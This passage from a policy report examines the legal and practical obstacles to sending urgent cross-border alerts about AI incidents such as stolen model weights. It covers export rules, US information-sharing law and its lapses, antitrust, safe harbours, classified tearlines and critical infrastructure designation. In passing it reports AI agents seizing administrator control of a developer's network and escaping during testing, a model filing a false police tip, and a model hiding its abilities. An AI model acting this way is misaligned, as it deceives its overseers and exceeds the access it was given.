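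| Technical indicators | Export rules, but the incident-response note probably covers them | Article 9(7) blocks the flaw; Article 36 blocks stored logs for foreign police | GDPR, if an address leads to a person |
| User data | Name and card may go; prompts need an exception | Article 36, plus a similar rule for personal data | GDPR, Article 49 |
| Model details | Most likely to need an export licence | State-secrets law and export controls | Export controls, for attack code |

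### Five ways to clear an alert in time

*A pre-cleared template* is the easiest remedy. The developer would show its short alert form to the Commerce Department in advance and agree on which fields it can fill in without asking again. This would cover the bare warning and most technical indicators. It wouldn't cover the prompts, because Congress imposed that restriction and the department can't waive it.

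*A standing licence* would go further on model details. Section 740.11 already contains a licence exception for certain exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the department could write one for an AI alerting body. But section 740.2(b) lets the department suspend any licence exception without notice, so a company in a dispute with the government could lose the permission when it needed it.

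*A treaty exemption* would be the most reliable option but also the slowest. Several of these laws already allow for international agreements. Section 202.507 of the bulk-data rule exempts transactions that such agreements require or authorise, and Article 36 of China's law requires officials to consider treaties when they answer foreign requests. For American chats, the CLOUD Act is a partial model. The Department of Justice explains that, under the Act's agreements, foreign authorities can serve their own orders directly on a US company without going through the US government. They would still need to know which company to ask, and they could learn that from a bare warning. Congress could go further by adding foreign governments and an alerting body to the emergency exception, perhaps only for countries with such an agreement.

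In a *staged release*, the company immediately sends what is clearly legal to share, then sends the rest as its lawyers clear it. This needs no new law in the United States or the EU, but the recipient may not be able to act on the first message. A Malaysian official who knows only that a stolen model is somewhere in the country can find a duty officer and wake a judge, but can't disconnect anything until the address arrives.

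*A local subsidiary* could report to its own government. This works well for evidence the subsidiary found itself, but less well for evidence from California, because sending controlled technology to a foreign subsidiary is already an export. Reporting this way can also put local staff in danger. In January 2015, police in São Paulo detained a Microsoft executive because the company wouldn't hand over a customer's Skype data, which was stored in the United States and which US law barred the company from providing.

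For the Californian developer, staged release with a pre-cleared template looks best. The developer could send the bare warning and the server's address to Malaysia within minutes and give the software's maker the details of the flaw. The thieves' prompts could follow through the FBI once someone there had a legal basis to take them. The prompt that defeats the safeguards should go to another country only if an investigator there needs it.

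## Protecting the company that reports

Sending an alert can be legal and still seriously harm the company that sends it. When the Californian developer's security team asks permission to warn Malaysia about the stolen weights, its lawyers will think about who else might read the message. A customer could quote it in a lawsuit, and a regulator could open an investigation. Rivals would learn how the thieves got in, and a foreign intelligence service might too. Staying silent is also risky, but any harm would come later and might never happen, so a cautious lawyer may well advise waiting.

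Lawyers also worry about losing legal privilege. In the United States, this privilege usually lets a company withhold its lawyers' advice, and investigations done for them, from people who sue it, but the company can lose it by showing the material to outsiders. After the American bank Capital One lost data on about 100 million people in 2019, it tried to withhold a consultant's report on the breach from customers who were suing. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank to hand over the report, mainly because it would have needed one anyway. The judge also noted that the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a developer risks little by sending a short factual alert if it keeps the lawyers' investigation separate.

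For warnings about cyberattacks, American law already deals with several of these fears, mostly through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

| Fear | What the 2015 Act does | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sues over the warning | Courts must dismiss the case | Victims can still sue over the theft itself |
| A regulator uses the warning against the company | Agencies can't use it to regulate lawful activity | They can investigate independently, and the activity may not have been lawful |
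| The company loses privilege | Telling the federal government doesn't waive it | No such promise for telling other companies |
| Someone alleges collusion with rivals | Antitrust exemption | Cyber threats only |
| Trade secrets leak through public-records requests | Agencies must refuse the requests | Prosecutors may have to disclose the warning in a criminal case |
| Rivals exploit what they learn | Recipients must obey the sender's lawful restrictions | They still know about the weakness |
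| A foreign state learns of the weakness | Nothing | – |

### How the 2015 Act works

The developer may want to send the server's address and details of the thieves' methods to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Amazon. Section 1503 of title 6 of the U.S. Code lets it share "cyber threat indicators" with both, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase probably overrides the Stored Communications Act, so the developer could include any of the thieves' prompts that it needs to describe the attack. Before sharing, it must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

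To be protected from lawsuits, a company that reports electronically to the federal government generally has to use DHS's system, with exceptions for follow-up messages and messages to the company's regulator. Staff reporting at night could easily miss this condition, and an email straight to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, might not qualify.

The Act gives a company little reason to report. Under section 1505, it creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one, so Amazon could read a warning and do nothing.

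A bigger problem for international alerts is that the Act covers sharing with the US government and "non-Federal entities", but section 1501 excludes any "foreign power" from the second group. Foreign powers include foreign governments, their agencies, and organisations that foreign governments openly say they direct and control. This last category could include an international alerting body, although that is less clear if the United States is also a member. The developer may still warn Malaysia, but the Act would not protect it as it does when it warns Amazon.

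### Stolen weights, escaped agents and viruses

The Act defines a *cybersecurity threat* as an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a system's security or the information in it. The definition, in section 650, doesn't require a human attacker. The theft in California clearly fits, because a description of stolen information is a listed indicator.

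The July break-in at Hugging Face fits too, and the administrator-level takeover that OpenAI found in its own network on 5 July probably does as well. OpenAI could have shared the addresses and hacking methods its agents used. The Act less clearly covers an explanation of how training had made the agents so persistent, although other developers might find that more useful than the addresses. The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits poorly because the model typed a lie into a form open to anyone. A model that hides its abilities from its developer doesn't necessarily threaten any computer system, so a warning about it might get no protection.

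Dangerous biological capabilities fall almost entirely outside the Act. If tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a lethal virus, that finding doesn't involve an attack on a computer. The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only where it lists what agencies may do with information that already qualifies as a cyber threat indicator. A prompt that defeats the model's refusals comes closer to qualifying, because "a method of defeating a security control" is an indicator. But the Act's security controls exist to protect information systems, and a refusal to explain how to grow a virus has a different purpose.

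Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover "a lot of what we need for AI". In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he still wants Congress to add newer problems such as distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. The Act excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms, and someone who distils a model through ordinary paid accounts could argue that they did nothing more.

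### The lapses and extensions

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025. It has since lapsed twice:

- From 1 October to 12 November 2025 there was no protection. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).
- It lapsed again for a few days until 3 February, when the president signed a renewal to 30 September, as the same law firm reported in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026).
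- A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

As of 5 December, Congress does not appear to have extended the Act further. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on government contacts with social media companies. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the Act for ten years.

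If Congress does nothing, warnings that companies sent before the deadline will stay protected, but a developer that discovers a theft on Saturday 12 December would have no protection for reporting it. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* finds that a lapse raises the risk most for companies that share threat information with one another.

Predictions about a lapse seem to have been too pessimistic. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that exchanges between companies "may collapse" without the Act. A year after the first lapse, Daniel had not seen "too much change", but suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged organisations thinking about starting to share. This is one person's impression, but it makes sense because banks that have exchanged warnings for 25 years can rely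 on contracts and habits, while AI companies are still deciding whether to share at all.

### CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

The Trump administration also shut down the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in early 2025, and the government has since replaced it. CyberScoop describes CIPAC as a forum where the FBI, the cyber agency CISA and the intelligence agencies could discuss threats with the owners of water, power and telecommunications systems.

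DHS set up a successor in the summer of 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It has councils for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for regions, and for industries that don't fit the usual sectors (Edwards 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). AI developers would fit most easily into the last kind. DHS has authorised ANCHOR-CI for two years and can extend it.

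Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, which shares threat warnings among health organisations, complains that ANCHOR-CI lacks the protections that let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory trouble. While the 2015 Act is in force, it would cover some of what they might share, such as the address of an attacking server, but not a frank discussion of why three companies have the same weakness. ANCHOR-CI may still be able to meet in private, because the law it is based on lets DHS exempt advisory committees from open-meeting rules.

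A council that meets only at scheduled times would be no use when a theft happens. It could be a good place for companies to agree beforehand on what they will tell one another, but its members need to feel safe talking about their own failures.

### What rivals may tell one another

US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge information exchanges case by case, and they worry much more about companies sharing prices and product plans than about them sharing hackers' internet addresses. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. A developer that warns its rivals about a theft therefore runs a fairly small antitrust risk, even when the 2015 Act has lapsed.

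The risk grows when companies decide together what to do about a warning. If three cloud providers agree to refuse the same customer, the customer could call it a boycott, which the 2015 Act expressly does not permit. It would be safer for the developer to send each provider the evidence and let each decide for itself. If several developers learned that their next models could help make a virus and agreed to delay them all, they would be jointly limiting what they sell. The Act wouldn't protect them, and although a good motive might help their defence, they would want legal advice before agreeing.

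EU law is similar but has no equivalent exemption. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and informal coordination that restrict competition, and a single exchange of sensitive commercial information can breach it. Companies can defend an exchange if it benefits consumers, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. But they must judge this themselves, and they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they get it wrong.

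In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The three companies had held technical meetings about exhaust cleaning. Such meetings can be legal as long as competitors don't make an agreement like this one.

AI companies can reduce the danger to themselves by keeping warnings narrow. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement as limited to managing risks to national security and public safety, and that limit should help. A company reporting a stolen model can describe what the model is able to do without mentioning its planned launch date.

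### Limited immunity for pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

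A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days. NASA's staff may phone with questions. They then remove the pilot's name from the report and mail back a dated slip as proof that the pilot reported. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who has the slip. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot is unfit to fly.

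TinyFish, an AI company, compares this scheme with SAFE, the Linux Foundation's draft exchange for reports of runaway agents. SAFE has no independent body like NASA to receive reports, and it has not yet carried out its plan to remove names.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that pilots use the system, but not how many would have reported without immunity or how many crashes the reports prevented. Denmark provides better evidence of how immunity affects reporting. In 2001 it passed a law protecting air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes within 72 hours, and reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. But reporting also became compulsory, so the increase can't all be attributed to immunity.

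It would be hard to give AI companies the same deal. Pilots mainly fear the FAA, which can choose not to punish them, but frontier developers mainly fear lawsuits from people they have harmed, and no regulator can waive those. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its AI safety law, so a promise not to impose that fine would matter little to a company valued at a trillion dollars. The exclusion for accidents would also rule out many AI emergencies. Immunity of this kind seems better suited to near misses, and perhaps to individual engineers who fear for their jobs after approving a test that went wrong.

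### Safe harbours proposed for AI

GovAI's plan to pilot safe harbours is the most cautious of the current proposals. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection it would take to change a company's behaviour.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes shielding developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Unlike a safe harbour alone, the deposit would penalise a company financially for keeping quiet, but someone would still have to discover that it had.

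People disagree about whether companies need the protection. Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, a think tank, argues that reporting lowers a company's legal risk by giving it evidence that it acted responsibly. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that reporting could lead to lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes both of them. They could both be right, since reporting a flaw helps a company that fixes it and hurts one that doesn't. An alert sent on the first night at least shows that the company acted quickly.

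Proposals also differ over which events to cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) leaves out attacks in which outsiders compromise an AI system, while the 2015 Act covers little else. A safe harbour for emergencies would need to cover both these attacks and incidents caused by an AI system itself, because a company that finds its weights on a foreign server may not know for hours whether a person or an AI agent put them there.

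### Accountability to victims

The main objection to these protections is that they protect the developer rather than the people harmed. Suppose the thieves use the stolen model to attack a hospital and a patient is injured. If the developer left an account unsecured, the patient has a fair claim against it, and a prompt report shouldn't cancel that claim.

Lawmakers can avoid this by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. The cyber-incident law CIRCIA does this in section 681e of the U.S. Code, which bars courts and regulators in the United States from using the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. The patient's lawyers can still demand the server logs and question the engineer who left the account open, so they are no worse off than if the company had not reported. In Germany, authorities similarly need a company's consent to use its data-breach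 notice to fine it.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the patient may never learn whom to sue. If the injuries would cost the developer $100 million in court, and victims have a 60% chance of tracing them to the developer when it says nothing, silence costs it $60 million on average. A confidential report that nobody can use in court doesn't change those odds, so reporting costs the developer nothing, but it also doesn't inform the victims. If victims had to be told about the report, reporting would cost the full $100 million. The developer would then save an average of $40 million by keeping quiet, unless the law added a penalty of about $67 million for concealment discovered later, since 0.6 × (100 + 67) is roughly 100.

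A reasonable compromise would be to keep the alert confidential while governments contain the damage, then require the company to tell the people it harmed. Hiding the incident would carry a heavy penalty, but lawyers would still have a reason to advise silence if they thought the company was very unlikely to be caught.

### What an international body could promise

An alerting body could offer some protections that a national agency can't. A 1946 convention makes the United Nations' archives inviolable, so police and courts in the countries that joined it may not search UN files, wherever they are. States could give an alerting body the same status by treaty. The body could also pass a server's address to Malaysia without saying which company reported it. It would need to keep the company's name while officials still had questions, and could then delete it, much as NASA does. Recipients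 might still guess the company, though, because there are so few frontier developers.

The alerting body's staff would know more about the weaknesses of AI companies than almost anyone else. They shouldn't own shares in those companies, and it would be sensible to make them wait a year or two before taking a job at one.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has to protect companies' secrets, because its inspectors see them at chemical plants. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The director-general can discipline anyone who leaks, and in serious cases can lift the person's immunity so that a national court can try them. But under the treaty the organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company could lose its secrets and have no claim against it. If an official of a member government leaked an alert, an AI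 alerting body could do little except stop sending that government the details of alerts.

The alerting body's promise of confidentiality might not bind a national court. Making the body's archives inviolable would protect only its own copy of an alert. A developer in California would have another copy, which an American judge could order it to produce, and a copy in Malaysia would be subject to Malaysian law. In a 1988 case about the International Tin Council, Britain's highest court held that documents an international organisation had deliberately given to outsiders lost their protection. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that some treaty obligations have no force in court until Congress passes a law implementing them, so a treaty promising confidentiality might not be enough.

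Member states would need to pass laws barring courts from using alerts as evidence, as CIRCIA does for reports to CISA. Every country where a victim might sue would need such a law. Until these laws exist, engineers should assume that a judge will read each alert, so they should state the facts, mark what is uncertain and avoid guessing who was at fault.

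## Sharing classified warnings with company staff

Sometimes a government learns of a threat before the company does. Suppose that a few days before the theft in California, the NSA intercepts a call in which two foreign spies discuss copying the developer's newest model through a contractor's backup account. If the developer knew, it could close the account in minutes. But the report of the call is classified, because the spies would change phones if they found out someone was listening.

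On 8 December 2026, the NSA said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026).

Companies also have less reason to report if they hear nothing back. An on-call engineer would probably see little point in warning a government that never sent warnings in return.

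### Getting a clearance

The obvious solution is to let someone at the company read the classified warning. In the United States, that person needs a security clearance, usually Secret or Top Secret, and can't apply for one without a sponsor.

Most people outside government get a clearance because their employer does classified work under a contract. The employer first needs a *facility clearance*, and must be sponsored for it by a government contracting office or a contractor that already has one. Approval depends more on who owns and runs the company than on its building, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruitment site. Officials will probably ask a developer with large foreign investors about its ownership.

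CISA sponsors people who protect critical infrastructure but have no such contract. A federal official nominates them, and a senior official at the same agency approves the nomination. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022) estimated about 550 requests a year from the private sector and state, local and tribal governments combined. By law, the Secretary of Homeland Security can also open the application process to others, which could include AI developers.

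The table gives the latest average times in days for staff of defence contractors, as reported by ClearanceJobs, another recruitment site.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives shorter times for the investigation, 40 days for Secret-level cases and 60 for Top Secret, but these figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases. It also shows that the backlog grew from 98,000 investigations in January to over 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

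If the company in the Friday break-in applied on the night of 8 January 2027, its employee could expect a Secret clearance around 24 July and a Top Secret one around 8 September. Hiring someone with a current clearance may be much faster, since the Pentagon approves moves between its own organisations in about two days.

Even an employee with a security clearance can't read a classified report at their desk. They need an approved room, and for the most sensitive material that room must be built to prevent eavesdropping. A developer without the required room has to send someone to a government building, which could take hours on a Saturday night.

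### Tearlines

An intelligence agency can also rewrite the warning so that nobody at the company needs a clearance. A *tearline* is a part of an intelligence report that gives the substance without revealing where it came from. The name comes from the line on a printed report below which the reader could tear off the releasable part. For the intercepted call, it might look like this:

| Classified report | Unclassified tearline |
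|---|---|
| Two named foreign intelligence officers, in a phone call on Tuesday | A foreign group |
| will copy the newest model through the backup account of a contractor they have bribed | may try to steal model weights through contractors' backup accounts |
| on Friday evening | within the next week |
| Recording attached | Source: potentially credible |
| – | Suspend these accounts and cap outgoing transfers |

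*Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the rules for tearlines. Agencies should generally answer a routine request within seven days and an urgent one within 24 hours. They should prepare a tearline as soon as they recognise an imminent threat. Raw reports that name a specific American target must come with an unclassified tearline from the start.

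These deadlines are reasonable, but the rules leave gaps. The formal request goes from one intelligence agency to another, so a company that suspects it is missing something needs an agency to ask on its behalf. "Urgent" means a threat to Americans or the United States, which probably excludes a threat to a hospital in São Paulo. Agencies may also leave out counterintelligence information, such as the fact that a contractor was bribed. The developer might then learn only that someone wants its weights, which it already knew, and not the detail that would have let it stop the theft.

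A separate directive, on the "duty to warn", requires agencies to warn people whom someone plans to kill, seriously injure or kidnap, but it doesn't cover model theft. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists both directives.

### What American banks get back

Banks send warnings through their sharing centre, FS-ISAC, and the government sends back some of its own. The U.S. Treasury runs an automated feed of cyber threat information for financial firms, according to its *Project Fortress Brochure*. American Banker's *Biden orders spy agencies to share more cyber-threat intel with banks* describes an instruction to share intelligence at the "lowest possible classification level", and notes that bank staff can apply for Secret clearances. Government alerts often contain internet addresses and file fingerprints, which a bank can check against its own records without knowing how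 they were obtained.

In an emergency, the government can also give people temporary access to classified information, which is called a *read-in*. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a classified video conference. Carrier Management (2013) reports that they heard "who was behind the keyboards" in a wave of attacks on online banking. US prosecutors publicly charged seven Iranians over the attacks three years later.

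So the FBI could arrange in one go what normally takes months. But by then the attacks had been disrupting online banking for most of a year, and it isn't obvious that knowing who the attackers were helped a bank keep its website up. A list of the machines sending the traffic would have been more useful to its engineers.

Officials warned companies faster in April 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent summoned bank chief executives over Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* describes a similar meeting at the Bank of Canada and another planned by the Bank of England. The speed is encouraging, but Anthropic had already announced the danger publicly, so officials had no secret source to protect.

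There is little evidence that these exchanges prevent attacks. The Treasury does not appear to publish how old its warnings are when banks receive them, or how often a warning leads a bank to find something.

Private briefings can also cause legal trouble. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that a warning from the Treasury Secretary is credible evidence of a risk that a company's board must oversee and may have to disclose. If nobody keeps a record, the board can't later show what it was told. A written tearline would also help by providing a record.

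Through the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, electricity companies can use classified intelligence without their staff reading it. The companies send data about their network traffic to a government laboratory, where analysts compare it with classified information and return unclassified warnings. An AI developer could similarly send a list of the addresses its servers contact. The government could then warn the developer without revealing its sources, though the developer would have to trust the government with the list.

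### Britain's Industry 100

Britain brings company staff into its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) through the Industry 100 scheme. Companies lend people for anything from one day a week to one day a month and keep paying their salaries. All participants need a clearance called Security Check. By October 2025 the scheme had 160 participants, its highest number yet, according to the NCSC. ITPro's *Inside the NCSC’s plan to create a national threat tracking A-Team* gave an earlier count of 127 placements from 87 organisations.

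Rival firms' employees work side by side. A witness told Canada's parliament that they meet on "new, neutral territory", according to openparliament.ca.

Someone who comes in one day a month will usually be absent when an urgent warning arrives, so the scheme can't deliver such warnings by itself. It is probably more useful before an emergency. Participants have helped build Share and Defend, the NCSC's system for passing on threat data, and an analyst who has worked with a developer's engineer will know whom to call. NCSC teams rated more than 80% of the participants "valuable" or better, which is good evidence that the government benefits but doesn't show what the employers learned.

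### What AI developers get in 2026

The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, originally the AI Security Center, is the most obvious place for a developer to get classified warnings. It is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. It promises "Intel-Driven collaboration with industry", though its mission statement puts military and intelligence systems and defence contractors first (NSA, *Super Intelligence Security Center*). In 2024 an NSA official said in an interview that the Collaboration Center was forming a small number of partnerships with important AI companies, in addition to more than 1,000 with cybersecurity firms (The Washington Times, 2024).

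Since then the government has added instructions to share more:

- A law passed in December 2025 requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. It may publish the guidance in classified or unclassified form, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).
- A presidential memo in June 2026 told the FBI and other agencies to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. Government Executive (2026) reports that one aim was to get new models to national security staff faster, so the memo wasn't only about protecting the companies.

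Outsiders can see only unclassified warnings, such as the advisory the NSA, the FBI and CISA published in September 2026 about Chinese companies distilling American models.

Much less is public about who receives classified warnings. In August the NSA's deputy director described the agency's part in the government's model-testing programme but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* reported in June that Anthropic engineers were working in NSA facilities. If so, they presumably have clearances, but helping the NSA run a model doesn't mean the NSA tells Anthropic about threats. No leading developer appears to have disclosed how many of its staff are cleared or how often they get briefings.

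A dispute over encryption is the best example of how the relationship works. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that this stayed secret for months. The government asked the companies to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. In early December the NSA published a warning, sooner than the companies had expected.

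So the companies and the NSA can discuss something very sensitive without a leak. But most of the information seems to have gone to the NSA, which largely responded with a request to stop. The NSA denies that it is slowing technology down and says it is helping to defend the companies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). A developer might still hesitate to report its next discovery if it expected the same response.

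### Foreign staff, rivals and suspicious customers

US clearances are generally limited to citizens, with rare exceptions, and many AI researchers are foreign. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says the NSA is considering requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies. One source said that some non-American cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own work. Similarly, in an emergency, the only engineer who understands the backup system could be barred from seeing a classified warning because they are not a US citizen.

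A cleared employee may not be able to help much either. Suppose the developer's security chief goes into a sealed room on Friday afternoon and hears about the bribed contractor. The chief can't tell the engineer on call why the contractor's backup account matters, and closing it without explanation might tip off the contractor and reveal the source. Before leaving the room, the chief should therefore agree on the exact words to pass on. "Close all contractors' backup accounts tonight, as a routine check" would be enough for the engineer.

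Briefings can also give some companies an advantage. If the NSA warns only its chosen partners about a flaw in widely used software, they can fix it while their competitors remain exposed. The partners might also learn that a rival is in trouble. It would be fairer to send the same tearline to every large developer and cloud provider at the same time, and to tell only the target that it is the target. A wide warning is more likely to leak, but it makes it harder for the spies to work out which of their conversations was intercepted.

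The hardest problem may be keeping trust abroad. After a crisis exercise, the Washington research institute FDD (2019) recommended clearing selected company staff in advance so that the government could share secrets with them quickly. It also wanted companies to be ready for the US government's demands in a crisis, which would worry foreign customers. In 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon, an American telecoms company, amid concern about US spying. A developer with engineers inside the NSA could find it hard to persuade the Chinese government, or even the Brazilian government, that its alerts contain everything it knows. Using different people for classified briefings and for contact with the alerting body would help a little.

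### Passing warnings through an alerting body

Countries classify secrets in different ways and share them mainly under agreements with governments they trust. NATO members have common rules, but a body that included both the United States and China would be very unlikely to get them. It could still pass warnings back if it never handled classified documents:

1. The NSA writes a tearline and gives it to the American focal point.
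2. The focal point sends it to the alerting body with a Traffic Light Protocol label, a confidence rating and an expiry date.
3. The body forwards it to the focal points of the countries concerned, which pass it to duty officers at companies there.
4. The companies search their logs and reply "found", "not found" or "can't check".

For step 3 to work, the warning's label would have to allow each focal point to share it with companies. The replies in step 4 matter because the NSA learns from them whether its warning was right, and the companies get something useful in return for checking.

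Recipients would have to act without seeing the evidence, so a government could invent a threat to get a rival's servers switched off. The body could limit the damage by asking companies only for low-effort, reversible steps, such as searching logs, until they find evidence of the threat or another government confirms the warning.

States give the IAEA details of their nuclear plants so it can check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA must protect commercial secrets and share what it learns only with staff who need it and, where necessary, its board. A state can also require inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises, so that no copy leaves. An AI body could do the same for disputed warnings by letting one or two of its officials read the evidence at the sender's embassy.

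The IAEA's dealings with Iran also show what can go wrong when the sender keeps control of the intelligence. By 2008 the agency had intelligence from member states suggesting that Iran had studied how to build a nuclear weapon, but it wasn't allowed to give Iran copies of much of it. Iran called the material fabricated, and the agency struggled to get answers about documents it couldn't hand over. Malaysian police could just as reasonably refuse to raid a data centre if they aren't allowed to see the evidence. Every warning should therefore include at least one fact that the recipient can check, such as the address of the server.

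## Deciding whether AI developers and data centres are critical infrastructure

Governments tend to give their best briefings and fastest help to companies they class as *critical infrastructure*, such as power grid operators and banks, whose failure would seriously harm the whole country. The label can also bring legal duties to secure systems and report incidents, and a lead agency that knows the company, though its effects vary by country. Britain, the EU and Australia list data centres or data storage, but none lists AI developers, so the law may cover the data centre where a model runs but not the company that made the model.

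### One developer in four places

Suppose the Californian developer owns no data centres and rents all its computing from one large cloud provider with sites near London, Dublin, Sydney and Washington.

| Place | Is the cloud provider covered? | Is the developer covered? | Authority to know | Best candidate for focal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, with more duties coming | Not clearly | Information Commissioner; later also Ofcom and the technology department | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) |
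| EU | Yes | Perhaps, if it sells its model online | Irish authorities, if the provider's EU base is in Dublin | Ireland's own cyber security centre |
| Australia | If it serves governments or other critical companies | Perhaps, on the same condition | Home Affairs; Australian Signals Directorate for incidents | Australian Signals Directorate |
| United States | Yes, but mostly voluntary | Arguably | CISA | CISA |

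The British government declared data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators a dedicated team of officials and priority help from the security agencies, but imposed no new legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would do so. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that it covers data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site for itself, even if the operator is established abroad. The technology department and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would jointly supervise them, according to Mondaq.

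The Bill has nearly completed its passage through Parliament. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Gowling WLG point out that even after the Bill passes, the duties would start only once further regulations are made.

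One megawatt can power about 70 of the eight-chip servers that AI companies use, but just one of these servers, drawing about 14 kilowatts, has enough memory to run the developer's stolen one-terabyte model. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, tells MPs that capacity is a proxy for how essential a site is, and that the Bill could still reach smaller sites as "critical suppliers" to essential services. This approach is sensible for preventing outages, but it would miss thieves who rent one server from a small firm with no important customers.

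A regulator might also designate the developer itself as a critical supplier, for example if hospitals came to depend on its model. Taylor Wessing (2025) says such suppliers would have security duties equivalent to those of other regulated companies.

On 19 October the government went further and tabled an amendment on AI security incidents. An opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), argues that the amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it is right, Britain could exercise power over the developer directly. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's AI rules.

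The EU's NIS2 Directive lists both cloud computing and data-centre services. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. It excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes, so a developer that built its own site could avoid rules that apply to cloud providers.

The directive's recitals also count software sold as an online service as cloud computing, so a developer that sells access to its model might qualify as a cloud provider. A developer that only trained and tested models in Ireland would probably fall outside the directive, even though OpenAI's agents escaped during testing.

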